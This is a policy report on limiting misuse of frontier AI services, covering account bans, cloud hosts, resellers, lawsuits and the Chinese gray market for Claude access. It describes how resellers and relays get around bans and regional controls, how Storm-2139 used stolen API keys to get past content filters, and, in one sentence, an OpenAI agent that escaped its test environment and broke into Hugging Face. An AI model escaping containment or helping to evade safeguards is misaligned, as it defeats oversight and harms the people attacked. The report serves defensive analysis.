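# Reducing misuse of frontier AI services: account bans, access rules and supply-chain controls

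## How people reach a frontier model and where access can be controlled

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models available at a given time. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google train these models and usually sell access to them, by subscription or by the amount of text processed, rather than the models themselves. Anyone who has a model's weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up the trained model, can run it without the developer. The developer therefore keeps the weights on computers it owns or rents. Customers send requests through a website, an app or an API, which connects a customer's own software to the model, and whoever runs the service can refuse any request.

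Companies and governments try to use those occasions to control access. The models that write software and summarise contracts can also help someone break into a network or run a scam, and the US government does not want rival states to have the best models at all. Companies close accounts, check identities and reserve some models for vetted users. Governments target resellers and the supply of chips. How well these measures work depends first on who stands between the user and the model.

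### From the account to the chips

The simplest way to reach a frontier model is to buy access directly from the developer. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, sorts what a seller can observe into four groups: the prompts and answers, the customer's identity (account, email, card), the network the request comes from, and the customer's behaviour over time. A developer selling directly sees nearly all of this and can refuse the sign-up, block a request or close the account. Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* lists repeated breaches of its usage policy, breaches of its terms and sign-up from an unsupported location as grounds for a ban.

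Payment gives the provider a billing address and card details, which help identify the user only if they are the user's own. Anthropic's terms from 12 November 2026 expressly forbid stolen payment data and false billing details, the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *Anthropic запретила перепродажу и проксирование доступа к Claude* (2026).

Many business customers never deal with the developer and instead buy from a cloud host, a company that rents out computing power and also offers other firms' models. According to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), 47% of Anthropic's 2025 sales, about $2.16 billion, went through Amazon and Google, which collected the payments and kept roughly 16 cents of each dollar. The host is best placed to observe these users. For example, requests to Anthropic's Claude through Bedrock, the model service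 of Amazon Web Services (AWS), go to AWS. According to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026), prompts and answers for every Claude model before Fable 5 stayed inside AWS, and Anthropic never saw them. When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, Anthropic required customers to agree to send it their data, which it would keep for 30 days. Anthropic no longer receives this data. According to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS now keeps the prompts for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 for up to 30 days and may review them.

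The host can also refuse service. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* provides for automated checks, questions to customers, and suspension of those who break the terms or don't answer. But the host has less reason than the developer to look hard for misuse. It earns a fee on each sale and sells privacy as part of the product, and CNAS notes that its strategy doesn't depend on any one model staying ahead. The big cloud companies also offer models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, the Chinese firms that Anthropic accuses of copying Claude. However, Amazon and Google hold large stakes in Anthropic, which gives them more reason to look for misuse.

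A routing service such as OpenRouter gives software developers one connection to many companies' models. It can present its own credentials to each company, so the model's host can identify the router but not the person using it. It also spreads requests over several hosts, so no host sees the whole pattern. The router's records would show that pattern, but CNAS found that it has no obligation to share them, and it earns more when it handles more requests. Some customers run routing software themselves, in which case no third party holds these records.

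Transfer stations are unauthorised resellers that pass requests through accounts they control. The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026) describes one that researchers at the identity-security company Okta examined. It had about 880 users and charged 5–15% of the official price per token, the unit of text by which providers bill. The operator could read every prompt and block any user, but its only business is selling unauthorised access. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company whose network relayed traffic to the service, put a phishing warning on the main site after learning of the operation, but appears to have declined to act on the address that handled the requests.

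Whatever route a request takes, the prompt has to reach the model in readable form, so a reseller cannot hide it from the company running the model. Providers put their filters at this point. Forrester reports in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* that Fable 5's filters could block requests about cyberattack, biology and chemistry and hand them to a weaker model, which by Anthropic's count happened in under 5% of sessions. Anthropic argues in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that the most sophisticated misuse can run across many sessions and accounts, and that some of it comes through credentials stolen from legitimate businesses. Filtering requests one at a time is not enough to detect such misuse, so somebody also has to store the traffic and compare it over time.

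Even complete logs cover only activity on the provider's own system. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel et al., 2026) examines this problem for AI agents, programs in which a model takes actions such as sending messages or running code. The provider can see the model calls and the account behind them but not what the agent does elsewhere, while the victim can see the harm but cannot trace it to an account. When an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment in 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face detected and contained the attack without learning whose agent it was. It found out only when its investigation and OpenAI's converged. The paper proposes that an authorised investigator plant distinctive content where the agent will read it, and that the provider then search its logs for that content.

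The chips that run the weights are the last link in the chain. A chip maker knows its buyer and profits from the sale, but it does not see the people whose requests the chip will later process. A company that rents out chips knows its tenant and can evict it, but may know little about the tenant's users. Chip controls are therefore a poor way to restrict individuals while a model runs as a service. They matter far more once someone else has the weights, either because the developer published them (an open-weight model) or because a thief took them. The developer's accounts, filters and logs then no longer apply, and the purchase or rental of chips may be the only step left at which another party can refuse. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* notes that the International AI Safety Report, an expert review published in February 2026, found misuse of open-weight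 models harder to prevent and trace.

### Enforcement, market-level control and regulatory redesign

Enforcement is action against particular offenders under existing rules. An example is Anthropic closing an account after discovering that someone opened it from an unsupported country. Lawsuits, seizures and prosecutions are also enforcement.

A market-level control acts on a whole supply channel, such as resellers, payments, cloud hosts or chips. For example, CNAS recommends that the US Treasury's financial-crime office issue an advisory to banks about transfer stations. If banks acted on it, all transfer station operators would find it harder to take payments, including those no AI company has yet identified.

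Regulatory redesign changes the rules or terms of sale to make misuse harder or less profitable for everyone. Companies from barred countries had been buying Claude through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere, according to Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025). In September 2025, Anthropic changed its terms to bar any company in which owners from those countries directly or indirectly hold more than half, wherever it operates. An Anthropic executive put the effect on revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to CNA's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities*. From 12 November 2026, the company specified that place of registration, headquarters and control all count, whether the customer buys from Anthropic, a cloud platform or a reseller. CNews' *Мы запрещаем вам все* (2026) reports that Anthropic calls this a clarification,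 not a new ban.

The categories overlap in practice, because a new rule has no effect until someone turns a customer away under it. They differ in how much an evader has to change. A banned user needs only a new account, but a company barred by the ownership rule has to change owners or lie convincingly about who owns it.

### Five kinds of misuse

Cyberattacks are the best documented of the serious harms. Chocron and colleagues cite a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in an espionage campaign against roughly thirty targets. Filters and stored logs both apply to this kind of misuse, but they can also hinder defenders, who use the same skills as attackers to find flaws. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* highlights the International AI Safety Report's conclusion that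 restricting harmful cyber uses without slowing defensive work is difficult.

The worry about weapons assistance is that a model could guide a novice through making a biological or chemical agent. Several companies strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule this out in testing, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. It remains uncertain how much this help raises the real risk, since making such weapons involves practical obstacles that no chatbot removes. But banning a user who already has the instructions does little good, so the model has to refuse at the prompt.

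In fraud and influence campaigns, a single message may not look harmful. A message in a romance scam may be ordinary prose that does harm because it is deceitful and reaches hundreds of people. A filter for dangerous chemistry won't flag it, so the provider has to notice how an account behaves over weeks or hear from the victims.

Access from barred countries is a different kind of misuse, because the request itself may be harmless. For example, a programmer in Moscow who asks for help with a spreadsheet breaks Anthropic's rules. Anthropic justifies these restrictions by arguing that authoritarian governments can compel companies under their control to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. Location and ownership rules address this risk, but they do not stop a fraudster in a permitted country.

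The fifth kind is copying through adversarial distillation, in which a rival collects a model's answers at scale without permission and trains its own model on them. The individual prompts can be harmless coding or mathematics problems, so filters for harmful content miss them. Securing the weights does not prevent this copying either, because the rival does not need them.

Copying is also where a company's interest is easiest to confuse with the public's. It hurts the developer first, because the developer's business depends on having a better model than its competitors. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that copying is also a safety problem because distillation transfers a model's capabilities without its safety measures. CNAS adds that Chinese security agencies already use DeepSeek's models. These are serious arguments, but they need evidence beyond the developer's loss.

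Some access rules have no safety purpose. In April 2026 Anthropic stopped letting flat-rate subscribers run third-party agent tools such as OpenClaw because heavy users were straining its computing capacity, though subscribers could keep using the tools if they paid by use, as HotNews.ro's *Anthropic a trântit ușa în nas aplicațiilor ca OpenClaw* reported. Enforcing safety rules, by contrast, can cost the company money. Customers who broke Anthropic's rules brought in an estimated 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and the company warned investors that stricter enforcement could slow its growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). The developer too can therefore profit from overlooking misuse. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), its filing for a stock-market listing, describes a legal duty to balance shareholders'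 financial interests against a public benefit, but leaves the company to decide how.

### What it means to reduce misuse

Companies most readily publish the number of accounts they have banned. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives 11.4 million for January to June 2026, and an earlier edition gives 1.45 million for the six months before. Because the total covers all types of violation, this almost eightfold rise might reflect much more misuse, better detection or stricter enforcement of country restrictions. It might even mean that bans were failing. CNAS describes networks in which a new account immediately replaces each one the provider disables, and each replacement adds to the count when it is banned too, so a higher total doesn't show that bans are reducing misuse.

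A better test would define success in advance. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, borrow one from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company names a measurable sign of danger and a measurable sign that its controls are strong enough for that danger. They scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies, and all twelve scored below 25% on stating how much risk the company would accept. Outsiders therefore have to judge a control by its results, and four results matter.

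The first is a drop in harmful use itself, such as fewer intrusions and fewer people cheated. This is the result people most want to know about, but it is the hardest to observe, because providers rarely learn what harm followed and victims can seldom identify the account involved. Reports of detected campaigns give only a minimum for the amount of harmful use.

Price and delay are easier to measure. A control can be worth having even if determined people get past it, as long as they have to pay more, wait longer or settle for something worse. The reseller that Okta examined is a bad sign on price, since its customers paid a fraction of the list price. However, a stranger could read their prompts, the accounts behind the service could disappear at any time, and such a seller may quietly substitute a cheaper model.

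Displacement is the movement of misuse to another account, provider, model or place after a control takes effect. When Anthropic closed many Russian users' accounts in October 2026, Inc. Russia reported that many of them were switching to OpenAI subscriptions, although OpenAI does not serve Russia either. In Anthropic's figures, their departure would look like a success. Displacement need not cancel the whole gain, since a misuser who moves to a weaker model can do less with it, but nobody can tell from one company's data how much of the gain remains.

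Bans and monitoring also burden lawful users. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals against bans in the first half of 2026 and reversed 42,000 bans, about 11% of the number of appeals. The error rate for all bans can't be calculated from these figures, because most banned users never appealed, and some of those will have been innocent people who gave up. When Bedrock customers were first required to share their prompts to use Fable 5, a German practitioner quoted by InfoQ called the requirement a deal breaker, and healthcare users asked whether they could legally send patient data at all. In September 2026 Anthropic responded by announcing a scheme under which eligible businesses keep the logs in their own cloud storage, automated systems scan them, and the customer's own staff review whatever is flagged. Until the scheme is ready, those businesses may use the models with no stored logs. For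 that period Anthropic has given up comparing sessions for some of its largest customers, although it considers this comparison necessary to catch sophisticated misuse and stolen business credentials.

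## Account bans and lawsuits by AI companies

AI providers first use software to pick out possible misusers from millions of accounts. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through a cloud product called Azure OpenAI Service. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), a court filing against people accused of breaking into that product, describes how Microsoft looks for misuse and responds to it. Classifiers, programs trained to recognise prohibited material, check prompts and answers, while other software looks for patterns of abuse. An authorised employee may then read the flagged material and confirm or correct the finding. Microsoft emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem, and it can suspend access if the abuse is severe or continues. It stores prompts and answers for up to 30 days, but reviewers may open only flagged material, so they don't see misuse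 that the software misses.

Detection works best on material that someone has already catalogued. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports of child sexual exploitation to the US clearing house for such cases. It made 12,614 by matching uploads against digital fingerprints of known images and 2,018 with a classifier that looks for images not yet in the catalogue. Fraud and hacking have no such catalogue. For misuse in general, Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse* describes a system that tracks each user's violations and acts when the violations pass a threshold, while staff decide unclear cases. The company also takes reports from users, according to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026).

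An organised group is harder to find because it spreads its work over several accounts, each of which may look ordinary. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an investment-scam network that used ChatGPT to write friendly replies to posts about golf, often by American men in their 40s who worked in medicine. OpenAI (2025) therefore looks for patterns of behaviour across many exchanges. Users often supply evidence that connects the accounts. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that asked ChatGPT to polish internal work reports, which revealed how the group was trying to stay hidden. Investigators also compare cases. One account had shared a video in a campaign of Chinese origin, and OpenAI traced the account to a separate operation it calls Nine-emdash Line.

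Anthropic says that users banned from its consumer plans can still log in to appeal, export their data or delete the account. An anonymous campaign called No AI Lockout complains that banned users get neither a real reason nor a real review. Providers also warn others. Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns* reported that OpenAI passed what it knew about two influence operations in October 2026 to the authorities. Microsoft's email to a customer can also serve as a warning, because a thief may be using the customer's account.

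### What the banned groups had done, and what happened next

OpenAI reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). The company can usually say far more about what a network did before the ban than after it.

The most successful influence operation OpenAI has reported came to light on 8 October 2026. OpenAI called it Dark Clark, after "Mia Clark", an invented person through whom Russian operators appeared to control a research institute called the Social Research Center. Its employees in Latin America interviewed experts and wrote reports, apparently without knowing whom they worked for. The operators wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation and influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia, and they also used forged documents and scripts for fake recordings. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed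 in 'most complex' influence operation* reported that OpenAI rated the operation five on a six-level scale of impact, a level it had never assigned before. OpenAI had evidence that the campaign had drawn public comment from politicians in several countries, so it had reached some of its intended audience before OpenAI banned the accounts.

The operation's full effect is hard to establish because the operators exaggerated it, asking ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for even where they had played no part. It is also unclear how much the ban hurt them. The institute's own staff seem to have produced most of its original content, as NDTV's *OpenAI Says It Shut Down Russian, Iranian Propaganda Networks Using ChatGPT* (2026) noted, and they can write without ChatGPT. OpenAI did not disclose how many accounts were involved or who was ultimately behind them, so an outsider would struggle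 to recognise the same people if they came back.

On the same day, OpenAI announced that it had banned the Iranian accounts behind an operation it called Bogus Bylines. The operation had used the names of seven invented journalists to pitch articles, largely about the conflict between the United States and Iran, to small and medium-sized news sites. About a dozen outlets published nearly 100 of them. The earliest article OpenAI found dates from July 2025 and the latest from October 2026, so the operation was still placing articles shortly before OpenAI announced the ban. Its social media comments attracted little attention. One persona's X and Instagram accounts also appeared to be suspended, which would make that name harder to reuse. But OpenAI thought the operation looked like the work of a hired contractor, who could invent another name.

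A smaller Russian case offers better evidence of what happens after a ban. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), the company banned accounts promoting the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. Fortune (2026) reported that the users had already got round OpenAI's restriction on customers in Russia. After the ban, the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, found that the institute's website was still publishing. It still listed UNICEF as a partner, which UNICEF denies. OpenAI had put the campaign's impact at the low end of level three, and most of its posts had few views. The ban took away a writing tool but did not shut down the outlet. It would still be a gain if the institute now publishes less, but showing that would require a count of its posts before and after the ban.

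Hackers may be banned only after they have broken into a target's systems. In November 2025, Anthropic published a report on what it called the first reported "AI-orchestrated" cyber espionage campaign, the case mentioned earlier in which a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code against roughly thirty targets. After a ban, a group like that still has its staff, its list of targets and anything it has already stolen. Anthropic counts banned accounts rather than groups, so its totals cannot show whether this group returned.

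Some misusers expect to lose their accounts, and a ban does not hinder someone who has already abandoned the account. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Bans ChatGPT Accounts Used by Russian, Iranian, and Chinese Hacker Groups* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking malware developer who treated ChatGPT accounts as disposable and kept moving to new ones. The developer had already released infected software disguised as a video game tool, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had spread widely.

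Others use several companies' models. In February 2026 OpenAI described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who wanted help planning a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user also had it edit status reports on a wider set of influence operations, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), published that week, warns that such operators may use different models at different stages of their work. Fortune cites another case, outside OpenAI's control, in which Russian-speaking criminals used Cursor, SpaceX's coding assistant, to hack a Belgian chemical company and six other firms in 2026.

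### Ban totals and wrongful bans

Anthropic (2025) counted 1.1 million bans in the second half of 2024. The total fell to 690,000 in the next edition (Anthropic, 2025), then roughly doubled before the almost eightfold jump to 11.4 million described earlier.

Users appealed 3–5% of bans in each of these periods, but the share of appeals that Anthropic granted varied much more. It granted 4% in late 2024 (1,500 of 36,000), 3% a year later (1,700 of 52,000) and 11% in early 2026. As a share of all bans, reversals roughly tripled between the last two periods, from about 12 to 37 in every 10,000. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more people, or its reviewers may have become more willing to admit them. The totals fit either explanation, and in either case tens of thousands of people wrongly lost their accounts.

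The totals also leave out undetected misuse, and they lack a comparison group of similar accounts that Anthropic treated differently, which would be needed to measure how much misuse the bans prevented. A provider can hardly leave dangerous users alone for an experiment, but it could introduce a new detection rule in some countries a few weeks before others and compare the two groups of countries.

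### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

Banning an account makes little sense when it belongs to an honest business whose access has been stolen. In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using stolen API keys, the codes that identify a paying customer's software, to produce forbidden images. The keys belonged to several Microsoft customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Microsoft traced the activity to a network it calls Storm-2139 and decided to sue.

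Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the network into creators, who wrote the software; providers, who adapted it and supplied it to customers, often at several levels of service and price; and users. Microsoft says the network generated thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities made without their consent.

Microsoft filed its case on 19 December 2024 in the federal court for the Eastern District of Virginia, against ten people it could not yet name. The court authorised Microsoft to seize a website the network depended on, and the filings became public on 10 January 2025, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024). In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, who appear to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Seven users in the case remained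 unnamed. Microsoft dropped its claims against a person in Illinois to avoid complicating a possible criminal case.

Microsoft relied on laws that were not written for AI. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers unauthorised access to computers and requires a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. Microsoft said its investigation alone had cost far more than that. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids breaking the technical locks on copyrighted works, and Microsoft argued that the software behind its content filters was such a work. It also brought claims under trademark law, the racketeering statute that prosecutors use against organised crime, and Virginia's rules on interference with property and contracts.

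A judge in Virginia has little power over someone in Iran, but the companies that manage web addresses ending in .org and .net are based in Reston, Virginia, and Microsoft argued that this gave the court jurisdiction. The seizure could therefore go ahead before Microsoft had named any defendants.

Members of the network immediately began speculating about who the unnamed defendants were and blaming one another, and some published personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. Suspected members also wrote to those lawyers to accuse others. One email claimed that a single service in this trade had more than 3,500 users, a figure nobody has confirmed. The quarrelling shows that members were frightened, but they could have carried on under new names. Microsoft presents it as evidence that the case deterred people, without reporting how many stolen keys were in use before and after the seizure.

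Microsoft said in February 2025 that it was preparing to refer the case to prosecutors in the United States and abroad. *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, Microsoft's list of past cases, reports that the seizure cut off the group's revenue but mentions no arrest or judgment. It does report arrests in Nigeria in one phishing case and prison sentences of two to three years in Egypt in another. In August 2026 Microsoft (2026) described three break-ins that could still supply the trade in stolen access, at AI systems of the kind that hold keys to commercial models.

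In an earlier case, Microsoft used a court order in December 2023 to seize websites belonging to Storm-1152, a Vietnam-based group that had created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts for sale. Microsoft reported that sign-up traffic fell by about 60% immediately afterwards, close to the share of sign-ups it had found to be abusive. That would mean nearly all the abusive sign-ups stopped, at least at first. However, Microsoft's list of cases says that *fraudulent* sign-ups fell by about 60%, which would leave two-fifths of them in place. Either would be a large effect for one court order, but a figure taken immediately after a seizure cannot show whether the sellers rebuilt.

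### Estimating how much delay a ban causes

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) proposes a way to measure how much a ban hinders the person banned. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The paper's safety case is written for a hypothetical AI company that wants to show that its assistant adds little to the risk of a novice causing large-scale harm, for example by making a pathogen.

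The company first hires testers to get harmful requests past its safeguards and records how long they take. When a tester would have been banned, the company tells them and adds a time penalty to their score instead of banning them, since a tester who keeps losing accounts spends less time looking for weaknesses. A second team sets the size of the penalty by trying to get past the company's identity checks and open new accounts. Experts then adjust the result for illegal methods that the testers cannot try.

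The penalty feeds into a model of how likely the novice is to succeed. Let *p*₀(*t*) be the chance of success after *t* days with an unprotected assistant, and *p*₁(*t*) the chance with safeguards in place. If the novice makes *Q* requests a day, and getting *r* requests answered costs an extra *E*(*r*) days of evasion, then

*p*₁(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*₀(*r*/*Q*).

Bans delay a novice who keeps opening new accounts, but they don't lower the novice's eventual chance of success. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 300 requests at ten a day would give a 10% chance of success after 30 days. If the company bans the novice 15 times along the way and each new account takes two days to obtain, reaching the same 10% chance takes 60 days, and anyone who gives up sooner never reaches it. If a new account takes an hour, the 15 bans add only 15 hours and hardly anyone gives up.

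To turn delay into risk, the model needs an estimate of how long people are prepared to persist, written as a probability density *f*(*t*). With *a* attempts a year and damage *D* from each success,

annual risk = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*.

The company calculates the risk without its assistant and again with the protected assistant, and the difference is the risk that the assistant adds. In this model the number of attempts is fixed, so bans don't discourage anyone from starting and work only by making more attempts run out of time.

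Clymer and colleagues admit that some of their six assumptions are false, but argue that a company can choose its numbers cautiously enough to avoid understating the risk. The assumptions that the assistant affects risk only through time and that each attempt is independent of the others look weak after Storm-2139. Its providers stole access and supplied it to many users at once, so one theft helped all of them. A customer of such a service spends money instead of time. Resellers of Claude and ChatGPT likewise replace their customers' banned accounts. The paper's novice has up to $30,000 to spend, so a realistic test would let the second team buy accounts as well as open them. The company would also have to repeat the test even if its identity checks stayed the same, because the price of an account can fall, though Clymer and colleagues think one test is enough for each set of checks.

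The risk model also assumes that the novice keeps making the same requests to the same assistant, but a banned user can switch to a competitor's model or to an open-weight model that no company can withdraw. The baseline is a world without the company's assistant, so it should include help from these other models. As they improve, the calculated risk that any one company adds will therefore shrink, even if the world is becoming more dangerous.

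The safety case also gives the company a month to respond when its safeguards start to fail, though the authors call this figure arbitrary. A month is enough in their example simulation, where risk crosses the acceptable limit three months after someone discovers a technique that defeats all the safeguards. That response time suits a project that takes a novice many weeks and does no harm until the end, but it is poorly suited to the Iranian campaign, which had been getting articles published for more than a year before the ban. The authors acknowledge that their approach is hard to justify where a few requests can cause serious harm.

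Even so, the model shows that outsiders would learn more from how long a banned misuser takes to get back in than from another total of banned accounts. Providers could estimate part of this from records they already hold. When investigators link a new account to one they banned earlier, the time between the ban and the new account's opening is the delay that the ban achieved. The estimate would miss misusers who returned unrecognised, who are probably the most skilled.

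## The resale market for Claude and ChatGPT access in China

A user in China who loses an account can often get a reseller to replace it. Anthropic and OpenAI don't sell to customers there. The Chinese government has explicitly banned only ChatGPT, but its national internet filter, the Great Firewall, blocks other US models too. Resellers nonetheless sell access openly. Feldman (2026), in *Inside the Black Market for America’s Artificial Intelligence*, describes a Beijing office building where about six tenants do so for a living. The building has roughly 30 tenants, according to an occupant cited in The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*. Resellers like these advertise on the software-sharing site GitHub, the shopping site Taobao and the messaging app Telegram, and take payment in yuan through WeChat or Alipay. DT Next's *Underground market for Anthropic’s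 Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* puts the number of resellers nationwide in the tens of thousands, but doesn't say who counted them.

### Suppliers, transfer stations, shops and customers

The trade is a supply chain in which few businesses handle more than one or two steps. According to *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026), account merchants register or acquire Claude accounts in bulk, and other businesses sell whatever is needed to pass the sign-up checks. Transfer stations serve customers through these accounts and replace the ones that Anthropic closes. Small shops buy access wholesale from the stations and resell it on Taobao. *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard, 2026), written for the security company Vectoral, also describes account pools, businesses that combine dozens or hundreds of accounts and supply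 the stations, though many operators run both a pool and a station.

Opening a station takes little technical skill. CNAS identified two free programs that manage accounts, customers and billing, and Lenhard found that almost every station he examined ran one of them. The programs are lawful, and ordinary companies use them to share their own accounts among staff. CNAS's scans found that an unusually large share of the servers running them were in Hong Kong and Singapore. Some of the stations' traffic crosses the networks of China Telecom and China Unicom, state-linked carriers that Chinese law requires to cooperate with the security services. Customers may therefore be exposing their prompts to the state as well as to the reseller.

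Qian found in *How to Use Banned US Models in China* (2025) that many Taobao sellers of access to US models had previously topped up game accounts or unlocked foreign services for a fee. One had been in business for 14 years and also sold antivirus software. The most popular seller of Claude had more than 50,000 transactions, including 7,000 repeat purchases. Taobao had little reason to interfere, and the state showed little interest in any US model except ChatGPT. Chinese rules require AI services to register, but most resale stations go unregistered and unpunished. The risk of punishment grows with the size of the business, which gives operators a reason to stay small.

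Students, academics, programmers and hobbyists account for much of the demand, and some companies route internal work through transfer stations. Many of the Taobao reviews in 2025 came from computing students, some of whom said Claude had helped them pass courses or get into PhD programmes. DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese alternative at the time, was often overloaded and refused even harmless questions that mentioned the Communist Party. *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026), by the cryptocurrency-tracing company Chainalysis, reports that payments from wallets with suspected links to China rise above normal in the days after a US company releases a model. Demand for the newest version may explain the rise, though Chainalysis could not confirm the cause. Lenhard also mentions larger buyers who collect answers to train rival models.

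Most of these customers break the terms of sale but do nothing dangerous. However, they keep the stations in business, and their ordinary requests help hide anyone with worse intentions, because the provider can identify only the station's accounts.

### Why closing one operator changes little

When a station closes, the account merchants still have many other buyers, and its customers can choose another station from public lists that rank them by price and reliability. Qian says a replacement can be running within hours. CNAS found that operators replace blocked servers faster than anyone can update a blacklist. One station, CloseAI, lists "ban cost" as a standard operating expense and claims Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent as clients.

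Stations are often short-lived. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 unauthorised resellers, not all of them necessarily Chinese, by searching the code that accompanies academic papers. Anonymous individuals ran 15 of them, only one had a valid Chinese company registration, and four had closed by the time the paper was finished. An authority that shuts down a station may therefore only hasten its closure, and a company that wants to sue may be unable to identify the operator.

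Action against payments would miss much of the money because that money stays inside China. Chainalysis surveyed 100 services and found that 40 took cryptocurrency, mostly stablecoins, which are pegged to an ordinary currency. The others depend on conventional payments, often through WeChat and Alipay, which US regulators have little power over. The bank advisory that CNAS recommends would probably obstruct suppliers' payments to AI companies more than customers' payments to the stations.

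Feldman argues that the US government already has the tools to act against resellers. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, argued in July 2026 that controls on named firms and countries lag behind the market, and that policy should also cover resellers and subsidiaries. Anthropic has tried to find the accounts of many resellers at once. Okta's *free tokens for sale* reports that Anthropic built a system to detect account abuse in Asian time zones, and now plans to remove it because it has developed other methods.

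### How many relays there are

Team Cymru, a company that analyses internet traffic, has published the largest count of relays, the servers through which stations pass requests. Its researchers confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning data, and Markovic (2026) reported in September, in *80,000 relay servers help users in China*, that the number had later risen above 80,000. The first 10,867 were spread over 457 networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11% of them, so almost nine in ten would still be running if the largest host removed all of its relays.

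Nearly all the relays in the first count ran one of two programs by the same developer. Of the newer program's 26 commercial sponsors, 15 sell access to AI models, two sell accounts, and most of the rest sell network connections. Taking the program off GitHub would do little now, because users there have made more than 8,000 copies of it.

The later total doesn't mean that the market grew sevenfold, because researchers who keep searching will find relays they missed before, and some of the early ones may have closed since. The totals also count servers rather than businesses. One operator can run dozens of relays, and a programmer might set one up for a few friends. Nobody can work out the number of customers from these figures.

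Team Cymru examined more closely a cluster of 304 relays rented from a few US hosting companies. Over eight days in late August, more than 4,000 internet addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to the cluster, about 13 for each relay. They uploaded about 14 terabytes and downloaded more than 7. The researchers also saw 17 relays send about 81 gigabytes directly to Anthropic's API and receive 1.4 gigabytes back.

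So much uploading could come from large-scale automated querying, but it could equally come from ordinary programming, since a coding tool may send a long stretch of a project with each request and receive a short correction. The researchers could not read the prompts or the answers, so they could not tell whether anyone was copying the model or otherwise misusing it. Team Cymru gave the relays' addresses to the AI companies. Repeating the scan a few weeks later, and counting how many of those relays had gone and how many new ones had appeared, would measure the effect of blocking them.

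### How resellers undercut the official price

Qian reports that stations usually charge one yuan, about 14 US cents, for usage that officially costs a dollar. Lenhard, who tracks 49 stations, found that the ten cheapest had median discounts of 94.1% to 97.8%. One package offered $3,333 worth of usage for 425 yuan, or about $60. He puts that price at 13 cents on the dollar, but it works out to less than two cents.

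A reseller that paid full price for access could not sell it for a tenth of that price for long. When resellers charge that little, someone else is covering the difference, often the AI company or its cloud host.

The simplest kind of resale uses free credits. Anthropic has given new API accounts $5 of usage, and AWS has offered $100 to Bedrock accounts. Poison Claude, the reseller described earlier, told customers that it relied on credits like the AWS one, according to The Hacker News. At its prices, a $100 credit sells for $5 to $15. The operator profits only if opening each account costs less than that, so a fairly small increase in that cost could end this kind of resale.

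For a fixed monthly price, a flat subscription gives heavy users far more usage than the same money would buy at the per-token rate. The company can afford this as long as other subscribers use much less than their allowance. A station splits one $200-a-month plan among several customers, so less of the allowance goes to waste. If it sells usage at a tenth of the official price, it recovers the $200 only if those customers use more than $2,000 worth a month at official prices. At a 97% discount, they would have to use more than $6,600 worth. Anthropic's usage limits determine whether a plan can supply either amount.

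A company can reduce resale by changing its prices. If every customer paid by use, resellers could not profit from dividing a flat-rate subscription, but lawful heavy users would also pay more. Anthropic's April 2026 rule against third-party agent tools on flat-rate plans was a partial step in this direction, but it has not ended subscription resale. By September, most of the relays in Team Cymru's first count ran a program whose latest version is designed to turn subscriptions into API access.

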